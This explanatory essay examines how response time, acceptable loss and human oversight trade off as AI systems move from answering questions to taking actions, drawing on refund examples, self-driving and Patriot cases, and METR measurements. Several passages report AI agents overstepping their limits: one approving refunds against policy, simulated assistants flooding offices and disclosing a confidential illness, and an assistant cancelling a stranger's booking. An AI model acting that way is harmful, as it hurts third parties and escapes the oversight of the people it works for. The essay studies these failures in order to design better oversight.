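# Response Time, Acceptable Loss and Human Judgement as AI Moves from Answering Questions to Acting

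## What changes when an AI system acts instead of answering

A dialogue tool is an AI system whose output has no effect until a person reads it and acts on it. Chatbots built on large language models, programs that produce text in reply to text, mostly began this way. For example, someone asks for a summary of a contract, reads it and decides what to do. Companies now also connect these models to software that runs commands, changes records and issues payments. The result is a semi-autonomous system, which carries out some actions itself while a person approves, watches or can stop it. The industry usually calls such a system an "agent". OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* reserves the term for systems in which the language model directs the steps of a task, which excludes simple chatbots.

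An organisation that moves an AI system from answering questions to acting wants it to respond quickly, and to fail rarely enough and with small enough losses to be worth running. It also wants someone accountable for the outcome to have exercised some judgement over it. These demands seldom conflict in a dialogue tool, but they do once the system acts.

### One refund under four arrangements

Suppose a customer writes to a shop asking for a refund on a damaged kettle. In the most cautious arrangement, the assistant only drafts a reply, and a clerk makes the whole decision. She reads the draft, opens the order, corrects any mistakes, sends the reply and issues the refund by hand. The model drafts the reply in seconds, but the customer has to wait for the clerk, perhaps until the next morning. If the draft is bad, the only loss is the minute the clerk spends rewriting it, because no money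 has moved and no customer has seen it.

The shop might instead let the assistant look up the order, fill in the refund and send the clerk an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one proposed action. Nearly all the delay is now approval latency, the time an action waits for a person to notice, read and decide. No money moves without the clerk's approval, but she now sees a summary the assistant wrote, whereas she had to open the order to write the refund herself. If the summary omits last week's refund on the same kettle, she may well refund it twice. The possible loss consists of the wrong proposals she approves.

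Next, the shop lets the assistant pay small refunds at once. Large ones still go to the clerk, who also watches a running list of payments and can halt them with a button. Most customers now wait seconds, and the delay that matters is instead the time to stop, which runs from the start of a harmful action until someone has detected and halted it. If the assistant misreads the returns policy, every small refund it pays in that interval adds to the loss. The clerk now judges whether the stream of payments looks odd enough to interrupt, rather than whether each small refund is right, and somebody else decided beforehand what counts as small.

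Finally, the assistant pays all refunds and the clerk audits a sample afterwards, so no customer waits for a person. A wrong payment stands until an audit finds it, and one outside the sample may never be found. The clerk's decisions can change the rules for future refunds but come too late to stop payments already made. Digital Today, a Korean outlet, reports a similar case described by Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, in which an AI customer-service agent approved refunds on its own without following the refund policy. This is a single second-hand anecdote, so it cannot show how common such failures are. The same article describes a beverage maker whose system did not recognise new holiday labels and kept placing production orders, each presumably unremarkable at the time, until the company had hundreds of thousands of surplus units.

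### The reader as a filter

A dialogue tool can be fast and often wrong without doing much harm, because its user reads every output and discards the bad ones. A programmer who asks for five ways to fix a fault and rejects four loses only a minute or two. The error rate that matters is the one that remains after this checking, which the developer doesn't have to pay for. Chat providers and agent designers both leave oversight to the user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that commercial chat providers disclose that their systems make mistakes and recommend that users check the answers, while agent designers have their agents ask for approval during operation.

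How well a reader filters out errors depends on their means of spotting them. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts the best-known failure. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but no such policy existed. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars. The chatbot had moved no money and changed no booking, but Moffatt had little reason to doubt its answer and bought a ticket. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* adds that a wrong answer can also cause an organisation to miss a deadline for handling a dispute, whether or not the chatbot had authority to promise anything. In the shop's drafting arrangement, an error does little harm because the clerk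 reading the draft can open the order and check it, but the same text could do more harm if a customer read it on the shop's website.

When output takes effect directly, even this weak filter is removed. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* describes a simulation by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, in which six assistants pursued a refund for a passenger who had missed the claim deadline. xAI's Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages within 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the local MP's office. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 found out about the illness of the passenger's mother from a confidential email, disclosed it to five organisations and wrongly gave it as the reason for the late claim. A dialogue tool could have drafted all these messages, but a passenger reading the drafts would probably have deleted the reference to her mother's illness. In the simulation, no passenger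 reviewed the messages before they were sent. The instruction was extreme (try everything, whatever it takes, and expect no help from the user), and Vals AI ran each model once in one scenario, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't provide a failure rate.

### Latency, loss tolerance and reversibility

Latency is the delay between a request or event and the response to it. Approval latency and time to stop are both delays of this kind. A long approval latency annoys the customer, while a long time to stop harms whoever bears the losses from the mistakes.

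Loss tolerance means how often and how badly a system may go wrong, and who may be harmed, before its operator must intervene or withdraw it. Network engineers use a similar phrase for something narrower, the share of data packets that a connection can lose before a call or video becomes unusable. Unlike lost packets, which are much alike and can often be sent again, wrong refunds vary in size, and a shop that has paid a thief cannot correct the error by repeating the payment.

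An accuracy score also doesn't define an acceptable loss. Two refund systems that each decide 990 cases in 1,000 correctly are both 99% accurate, but their errors can cost very different amounts. If one overpays by £5 in each of its ten errors, the shop loses £50. If the other sends £2,000 to each of ten fraudsters, the shop loses £20,000. A system that wrongly refuses refunds to ten honest customers has the same score, but the customers bear the loss.

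Much also depends on whether anyone can undo the effect of an action, and how quickly and easily. Business Today's *AI assistant hacks gym booking system in first known Australian autonomous cyberattack* reports that a Melbourne man asked his assistant whether it could move him up the waiting list for a class. The assistant sent a cancellation for the stranger in first place, and the booking system accepted it. When the man asked for the stranger's place back, the assistant could not restore it, because the software let anyone remove a name but gave the assistant no way to put one back. The person who lost the place had no part in the arrangement.

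OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool an agent can use as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as whether it can change data, what permissions it needs, how much money is involved and whether its effects are reversible. It also recommends that order cancellations, payments and large refunds go to a person until confidence in the agent grows. Reversibility also affects whether the customer has to wait for that person. If the shop can recall a payment for an hour after sending it, the clerk can check it in that time without delaying the customer. If the shop can't recall it, a check can prevent a loss only if it happens before the payment is sent.

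### Judgement and a click of consent

Human judgement here means weighing what no rule has settled. For example, a customer might ask from hospital to return something on day 31 of a 30-day returns period. Or she might have sent back three damaged kettles this year, and someone has to decide whether she is unlucky or dishonest. A clerk who judges such a case looks at the particulars and could explain the decision afterwards. A click on "allow" doesn't show that the person who clicked weighed anything.

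Software cannot readily tell a considered approval from an automatic one. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) describe a prototype that pauses an agent at set checkpoints, shows the proposed action to a reviewer and resumes according to the reviewer's decision. They ran 50 tests for each of three applications and, so that the runs could finish unattended, connected the checkpoints to a script that approved everything. They disclosed this, and the audit trail recorded it. The pausing and resuming still worked without a human reviewer. A firm whose clerk approves every prompt without reading it has much the same set-up, except that its records name the clerk as the approver.

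*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that where approvals are a formality, the system has more autonomy in practice than the policy states. It proposes asking for evidence of the review itself, such as how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows the consequences. Testers can also insert proposals that contain a material error, blocked from taking effect, and see whether reviewers notice. One reason they might not is approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many prompts.

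Accountability means that a named person or body must explain an outcome and bear its consequences. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own words, and the tribunal rejected this. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* observes that an AI agent cannot be sued, jailed or struck off. Responsibility must therefore fall on one or more of the firms that built the model, supplied the tools, hosted the system and put it to work, each of which controls only a part. Accountability can exist without judgement, as with the shop that automatically pays all refunds and is accountable for every one, although nobody considered any of them. Perhaps worse, a clerk with hundreds of prompts to clear may be blamed for a decision she had no time to make. IMDA, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, asks organisations to define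 who is responsible for what, to require human approval at significant checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether the human oversight still works.

### Where the person stands

A person in the loop approves each action, as the clerk does when she answers a prompt for every refund. A person on the loop watches and can interrupt. A person can also review the records after the fact. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces the phrase "in the loop" to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential acts, and to machine learning, where human feedback trains the model. Someone answering an approval prompt may be doing all three at once.

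These positions also differ in what the person can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error, while an operator who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. A manager who approves "refund everyone affected by the recall" will not notice that the assistant has entered £500 instead of £50.

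In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all practitioners agreed that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a shift to a human on the loop. One interviewee from the energy industry would start with humans in the loop and gradually remove them as confidence grows. A defence-surveillance project was the exception, because national law there requires human responsibility for lethal decisions whatever the technology can do. These interviews show what practitioners expect but don't establish whether the shift will be safe.

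*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides a finer scale. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without user involvement. The five levels are named after the user's role, and the examples are the paper's own classifications as of June 2025.

| Level and user's role | Division of work | Control the user keeps | Example |
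|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | Nothing happens without the user's call or approval | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | The user can edit the agent's work or take it over | OpenAI's Operator (despite its name) |
| 3. Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks for expertise and preferences | The user can request changes | Google's Gemini Deep Research |
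| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | The user approves or refuses, and can list in advance what needs approval | Devin, a software-engineering agent |
| 5. Observer | The agent plans and does everything | The user can read logs and press an emergency off switch | The AI Scientist, a system for automated research |

"Approver" is a higher level on this scale than the word suggests. A clerk who must approve every refund is closer to an operator, because approval before each action is a level 1 control. She becomes an approver when the assistant pays small refunds on its own and asks her to approve large ones, and something close to an observer when it pays them all. These roles fit a shop only loosely, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, and in a shop the customer makes the request while the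 clerk supervises.

They mainly argue that autonomy is a design choice distinct from capability. To illustrate this, they keep the model, the tools and the request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) constant and vary only the user's role. At level 1, the user does the searching and the agent suggests queries. At level 4, the agent picks the datasets and asks the user for passwords and a final confirmation. Similarly, the shop could use the same model in all four refund arrangements, and a better test score would not oblige the shop to move from one to the next. Capability does limit which choices are sensible. They propose an evaluation that starts with no user help and adds more until the agent reaches a set success rate. This gives the minimum user involvement the agent needs for the task, though a shop may choose more.

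### How the demands conflict

Checks can be automated. In the design by Luo and Leon-Garcia, software tests each proposed action and can allow it, block it, alter it (by capping an amount, for instance) or pause it for human review. In the last case, called escalation, the system passes the decision to a person, which adds time spent waiting for them to respond.

The trade can be written down. Let *p* be the share of proposed actions that are wrong and *L* the average loss from a wrong one. A person checks a share *q* of all actions before they take effect, chosen at random, each check adds an approval latency *t*, and the reviewer's detection rate, the share of wrong actions she catches, is *d*. Then, per action,

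average added delay = *q* × *t*

average loss = *p* × *L* × (1 − *q* × *d*)

More checking reduces losses but adds delay. For example, a hypothetical shop handles 1,000 refunds a day, of which 2% are wrong at £40 each. With no checks, it loses £800 a day and nobody waits. If clerks check every refund and catch 90% of the errors, the loss falls to £80 a day, but each customer waits 32 minutes, 30 for a clerk to open the prompt and two for her to read it.

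Suppose the shop now tells its clerks to hurry, and reading time drops to ten seconds and detection to 30%. The loss climbs back to £560, yet the customer still waits just over half an hour, because reading accounted for little of the delay. The shop does save wages, since careful reading took about 33 hours of clerks' time a day and quick reading takes under three. If prompts pile up because there are too few clerks, hurrying would also shorten the queue, but it would still reduce the detection that justified the check. The formula assumes that clerks pick refunds at random. A shop that can tell which refunds are risky, and sends only those to a careful reader, gets more protection for the same amount of waiting.

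## How long a person needs and how long the task allows

When the shop checked every refund, customers waited 32 minutes for a check that took two minutes, and reading faster barely shortened the wait. Longer jobs follow the same pattern. The total time a semi-autonomous system needs has four parts. Model time is how long the language model takes to produce its text, including any reasoning it writes out first. Tool time is how long other software takes to do what the model requests, such as running tests or searching a database. Network time is how long the exchanges between machines take. Approval latency is how long the system waits for a person's answer.

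### Sixty steps and ten approvals

Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to replace an outdated component throughout a program. The job takes 60 steps of six seconds each, and for simplicity all six seconds are model time. Without stopping for approval, the assistant finishes in six minutes. If ten of the steps need the programmer's approval, the total time depends mostly on where she is. She answers each prompt in 20 seconds when she is at her desk, but each prompt waits 15 minutes when she is in and out of meetings.

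| Arrangement | Time for the steps | Time for approvals | Total | Total with a model twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approvals | 6 min | none | 6 min | 3 min |
| Ten approvals of 20 seconds | 6 min | 3 min 20 s | 9 min 20 s | 6 min 20 s |
| Ten approvals of 15 minutes | 6 min | 2 h 30 min | 2 h 36 min | 2 h 33 min |

Doubling the model's speed saves three minutes in every case, which is half the job's total time when nobody has to approve anything but less than 2% of it when the programmer is away.

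At her desk, she spends most of the 20 seconds reading and deciding. When she is away, reading and deciding take no longer, and the other 14 minutes and 40 seconds pass before she notices the prompt. To save that time, the assistant could alert her phone or carry on with steps that don't depend on her answer. It could also collect all ten proposals and ask once, which would cut the total to about 21 minutes plus the extra time to read ten proposals. This works only if no proposal depends on her answer to an earlier one.

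### Response times for someone who is waiting

The standards for response time in dialogue products come from human conversation and from screen interfaces. In conversation, the gap between turns is typically about 200 milliseconds, because people start preparing a reply before the other speaker has finished. A voice assistant that waits for the end of a question before working on it will seem slow. For screens, designers have long used three limits that the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen popularised in the 1990s. A response within 0.1 seconds feels immediate, one within a second leaves the user's train of thought intact, and after about ten seconds the user's attention moves to something else.

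All these figures describe someone who is sitting and waiting. Someone who delegates a job has usually stopped waiting, and cares whether it will be finished properly when she comes back. It makes little difference to her whether the assistant took three minutes or six. A developer who aims for a one-second response in delegated work is improving a response time that the user no longer notices, and may leave out reasoning or checks that she would have wanted.

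The ten-second limit still matters for delegated work, but for a different reason. If the programmer's attention has moved elsewhere after ten seconds, a prompt that appears three minutes into the job goes unanswered until she notices it. An assistant that asks questions at the start, while she is still looking at the screen, gets answers in seconds.

### When longer reasoning saves time

Many language models can write out intermediate reasoning before they act. More reasoning often produces better decisions, but the model has to generate every extra word, so the response arrives later. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what a mistake or an interruption costs. If extra reasoning adds *r* seconds to each of *n* steps, and thereby avoids *k* interruptions that would each have cost *a* seconds, it saves time overall when

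*k* × *a* > *n* × *r*

In the programmer's job, six extra seconds of reasoning at each of the 60 steps would add six minutes. If the programmer is away, the slower model saves time overall by avoiding a single 15-minute wait, for instance by finding an answer in the program's documentation instead of asking her. If she is at her desk, it would have to avoid more than 18 interruptions to save time, and there are only ten. The slower model might still be the better choice for her, because an error that reaches her customers does more harm than a six-minute delay.

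The calculation changes again when events continue while the model is working. A car at 45 miles per hour covers about 20 metres in a second, so each second its software spends confirming what it has detected leaves that much less road for braking.

### What a person needs in order to intervene

A person can control an outcome only if

time available > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

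The time available runs from when the first sign of trouble could reach the person to the last moment when an action would still help. That moment comes before the harm itself, because brakes and payment recalls take time to work. Suppose a clerk checks a list of refunds every five minutes, and each payment becomes final after ten seconds. By the time she notices a bad refund, it will usually be final, so her stop button can prevent only later payments.

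An approval prompt makes this condition easier to meet because the action waits until the clerk answers, but this delays everyone else. If the shop sets the prompt to approve automatically after 30 seconds without an answer, the clerk has a deadline again and no control over any refund she fails to notice in time.

Researchers have measured the right-hand side of the condition most thoroughly in cars. A conditionally automated car drives itself while the driver reads or watches a video, and asks the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on this handover. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input, which researchers generally recognise by a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10%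 of the way. The time budget is the time the car allows for the handover, so it must be at least as long as the takeover time.

Most of the evidence comes from driving simulators, where the experimenter chooses the hazard and how long the driver has to respond. In a typical study, *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* (Li, Xuan and Li, 2023), each of 40 drivers completed four runs, in heavy and light traffic, with three or five seconds to take over. *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* describes an experiment on a rig built around real vehicle hardware, which gave drivers four or five seconds to take over at 60, 80 and 100 kilometres per hour.

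Liang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues of 520 takeover times, which averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Only one exceeded 8.7 seconds. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) explains that each value is the mean for all the drivers in one experimental condition. Individual drivers' times must vary more than these means do, because each mean can include drivers much slower than the average. In takeovers without an emergency, Eriksson and Stanton recorded times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

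Response times vary widely even among drivers in the same condition. In an experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, younger drivers who had been reading and faced no urgent hazard took 3.61 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.79. Older drivers took 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84. In a study by Körber and colleagues, the mean for young drivers with no other task rose from 2.58 seconds in light traffic to 3.52 in heavy traffic. The distributions typically have a long tail of slow responses, so a manufacturer that allows only the average time leaves a substantial minority of drivers without enough.

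Drivers appear to take over faster in real cars. Across 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, the mean time for each manufacturer ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. People who test cars for a manufacturer presumably expect to intervene, so these figures are weak evidence of how quickly a private owner watching a film would respond.

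A longer time budget improves drivers' responses, but only up to a point. When the budget is tight, drivers respond quickly but poorly, and sometimes overreact. When a request comes very early, they may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long a particular driver will need in a particular situation and add a buffer. They call the approach promising but say it needs further investigation.

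Takeover time also ends at the driver's first input, when the car may still be in danger. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied driving on ordinary roads rather than in simulators, in cars that the driver must supervise at all times. They collected 16,446 short recordings from 364 drivers and analysed 6,206 in which the driver took over while keeping lane or following another car. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off, so there was often no takeover request from which to measure a response time.

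In 2,031 of the cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou compared the shortest time to collision (how long until the vehicles would meet if neither changed speed) in the five seconds before that moment with the shortest in the five seconds after. It was lower afterwards in 78.5% of cases. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. A conflict therefore doesn't end as soon as the driver takes the wheel or brakes, and a time budget that covers only the takeover leaves out the time needed to resolve the conflict. These results don't show that the handover caused the danger, since drivers probably intervened because the gap was already closing.

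### Deadlines from conversation to missile defence

How much time is enough depends on who or what sets the deadline. Deadlines in coding, card payments and cyber defence vary so widely that only their order of magnitude is useful.

| Work | What sets the deadline | Rough time | Room for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The other speaker's expectations | About 0.2 seconds between turns | None before the reply, but the listener can question it afterwards |
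| Coding | Whoever wants the program | Minutes to days | Ample, except when a command changes a live system |
| Card payment | A customer waiting at the till | Seconds | The cardholder can confirm; bank staff can usually look only afterwards |
| Driving | Speed and distance to the hazard | Seconds | Enough for a driver who is already watching, often too little for one who isn't |
| Cyber defence | The attacker | Seconds to weeks | Enough to investigate a slow intrusion, too little to stop a fast one by hand |
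| Missile defence | The missile's flight | About a minute for one crew in 2003 | Enough to refuse to fire, little for making enquiries |

The organisation that runs the system controls some of these deadlines. A software company can let a change wait until morning, but people responding to an attacker or a missile cannot extend the deadline. The same job can also move from one row of the table to another. An assistant that edits a copy of a program leaves plenty of time for review, but once it can delete records in the company's working database, the deadline for review becomes the moment before the command runs.

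### One second in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

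The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then went back and forth before settling on a bicycle. It never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to predict that she was crossing. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

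By then, avoiding her required harder braking than the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second in such an emergency, while the software verified the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it did this to prevent false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. The car did not alert the operator when the suppression began. When the second ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its limits, and Uber's design did not allow maximum braking just to soften an impact. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before it hit her. The operator started to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, which occurred at 39 miles per hour, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

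Judged by the takeover studies, the alert came too late to be useful. It gave the operator 0.2 seconds, and no experimental condition in Zhang's meta-analysis had a mean takeover time below 0.69 seconds. Even an alert at the start of the suppression would have given her less than half the average takeover time. Uber's arrangement could work only if the operator was already watching the road and recognised the danger without help from the car.

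The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again only about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. An operator whom the car first had to alert would not have had that time.

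The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its operators poorly and taking no measures against their growing inattention. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two to one. It had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking because of possible radar interference. Both decisions removed a safeguard that didn't depend on the remaining operator's attention.

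Uber later phased out the one-second suppression and allowed the car to brake hard even when it could only reduce the impact. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If Uber's own after-the-fact estimate is right, the car had enough time to avoid her without human help but lost most of that time because of the classification fault.

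An Arizona prosecutor found Uber not criminally liable (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). In 2020 prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She later pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Reuters, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023). Vasquez, whom Uber had relied on as a last resort, was the only person criminally punished, though that outcome may not be typical.

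### One minute in Kuwait

Fifteen years earlier, in the first days of the 2003 Iraq war, a Patriot crew in Kuwait had far more time but mistakenly shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both men on board. Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks incoming objects by radar and fires missiles at them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official British inquiry.

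As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew's screen showed a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the airmen did not know about it. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and fired. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation concluded the crew had acted within existing procedures and rules of engagement.

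A minute is more than twice the longest takeover time that Eriksson and Stanton recorded, and the crew had no trouble noticing the symbol, deciding and firing. But they couldn't find out in that minute that the symbol was wrong, and more time is of little use to someone who can consult only the system that made the error. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and its only contact with headquarters was a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. It also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew identify the Tornado as friendly.

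The Patriot crew could, however, have waited. The inquiry found that if they had, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Uber's car, by contrast, let a second pass in which it should have warned its operator or slowed down. A pause helps when new information is likely to arrive during it, and is least risky when the system reduces the danger in the meantime.

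On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles also destroyed a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, examined both shootdowns. It described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. In this war, however, Patriot units engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The error rate was roughly one shootdown per 20,000 sorties, which would be impressive in many settings, but with so few real targets among so many friendly aircraft, Patriot fired at two friendly aircraft and only nine enemy missiles.

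The Board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, along with better identification and communication. The official findings don't establish whether slower, more deliberate crews would have stopped all nine missiles, so they don't show how much the extra control might have reduced protection.

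### When the deadline is too short

If a person can't meet the deadline, the organisation can slow the process down. The NTSB estimated that the car was about 243 feet from the crash site when it came out of the last bend and an attentive driver would have seen Herzberg. A car covers that distance in just under four seconds at 45 miles per hour, and in between six and seven at 25. The lower speed also cuts the braking distance to less than a third. Similarly, a shop can hold a large refund for an hour before paying it. Passengers and customers then have to wait longer, and an organisation responding to an attacker can hardly ever slow the process down.

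Another possibility is a safe state, a condition the system can enter on its own and stay in until someone has time to look. An AI assistant can save its work and stop. In 2018 Arizona required developers who tested cars with nobody inside to state that the cars could reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a complete stop, if the automation failed. In studies of drivers taking over from automation, the car typically begins to slow down when it signals the driver to take over, which gives the driver slightly longer. But a car stopped in the fast lane is a hazard, and if it calls a remote human assistant, the network and the time it takes to get that person's attention add delays. A Patriot crew who believed that a missile was approaching could not treat holding fire as a safe state either.

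The remaining option is for a responsible person to decide beforehand where, when and on what the system may act. The system then acts within those limits without asking. The shop's manager might allow automatic refunds only if they are for £20 or less, for orders from the past 30 days, and to the card used to pay. Uber limited its cars to roads it had mapped, speeds of up to 45 miles per hour, and weather without heavy rain or snow. Patriot's classification criteria and rules of engagement were also judgements made beforehand, and the US directive on autonomous weapons relies partly on limits of time and area.

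Deciding in advance has an advantage over clicking under pressure, because the manager can look at last year's refunds, consult colleagues, take a week over the decision and put her name to it. Limits also need enforcement. Uber's software would not start outside the mapped routes, but operators had to observe the weather restrictions themselves.

### Whether advance judgement can foresee the case that matters

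One objection is that nobody can list every situation in advance, and someone may die in a situation the list left out. Tempe and Kuwait support this objection less well than they first appear to.

Uber's cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times. Operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and that their training covered such crossings. Yet the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the person's movement, and only while it consistently classified the person as a pedestrian.

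Much the same was true of Patriot. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and wondered why nobody had properly fixed it. The British inquiry found that the classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, when they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. But nobody had foreseen the combination of a silent transponder, missing codes, a poor radio link and a descent at the wrong angle, and the objection is right about combinations like that.

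However, a limit can be useful even if the people who set it didn't foresee the details of a case. A rule that the car must slow down for anything in the road that it can't identify would have covered a woman pushing a bicycle, even if nobody had thought of that case. The car would also brake more often for harmless objects, which is the problem Uber was trying to avoid. Someone can decide in advance how many false alarms to accept to avoid one death. The objection is much stronger where no cautious default exists. If holding fire may kill the crew and firing may kill a friendly pilot, a general rule of caution doesn't help, and the outcome depends on how well the criteria distinguish threats from friendly aircraft.

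A person on the spot does not automatically supply the missing foresight either. The Patriot crew approved the launch, but they applied criteria that others had written and had almost no independent means of checking them. A live decision improves on one made in advance when the person has both enough time and a source of information that the system lacks. Otherwise the effort is better spent on the limits, including checking whether the conditions they assume still hold. Patriot's limits assumed heavy missile attacks, but the system operated among many friendly aircraft. The second shootdown came less than two weeks after the first, so a review of the limits would have had to finish within days to prevent it.

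## How much loss an organisation can accept and how it is capped

A manager who sets limits in advance has to decide how much loss to allow. A low error rate per step can lead to a high error rate for the whole job, because a system that acts takes many steps and each one can go wrong.

### How small errors add up

If each step of a job succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *p*ⁿ.

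| Reliability per step | All 10 steps succeed | All 50 steps succeed | All 200 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% |

If each step is 99% reliable, four in ten 50-step jobs contain at least one error. For 99% of those jobs to be free of errors, no more than about one step in 5,000 could fail.

Real steps are seldom independent, partly because an assistant can correct some of its errors. When a coding assistant breaks something, a test may fail, and the assistant can read the error message and try again. If it repairs 80% of its mistakes this way, 99% reliability per step becomes 99.8%, and the 50-step job succeeds 90.5% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, attributes models' growing ability to complete long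 tasks mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. Correction helps less with actions that have outside effects, because a mistake such as paying a refund to a thief produces no error message.

Errors are also not independent when they share a cause. Without checks, about 20 of the hypothetical shop's 1,000 daily refunds are wrong, and it loses £800 a day on average. If the errors are independent, the shop makes between 10 and 30 wrong refunds on nearly every day. But suppose the assistant makes no errors for 49 days, then misreads a new returns policy on the 50th and gets all 1,000 refunds wrong. The average loss is still £800 a day, but the shop loses the full £40,000 on the 50th day.

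Repeating the work gives little protection against errors that share a cause. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the shop ran the same model twice and paid only when both answers agreed, it would catch some of the occasional errors but few of those the model makes every time.

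### Succeeding half the time and nearly always

METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which METR expects it to succeed 80% of the time. In March, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon works out at about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth as long.

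Anthropic's later Claude Mythos Preview did better. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the 50% horizon of an early version as at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives its 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used, so the gap between the two horizons is at best approximate. In any case, an 80% success rate would be very poor for paying refunds.

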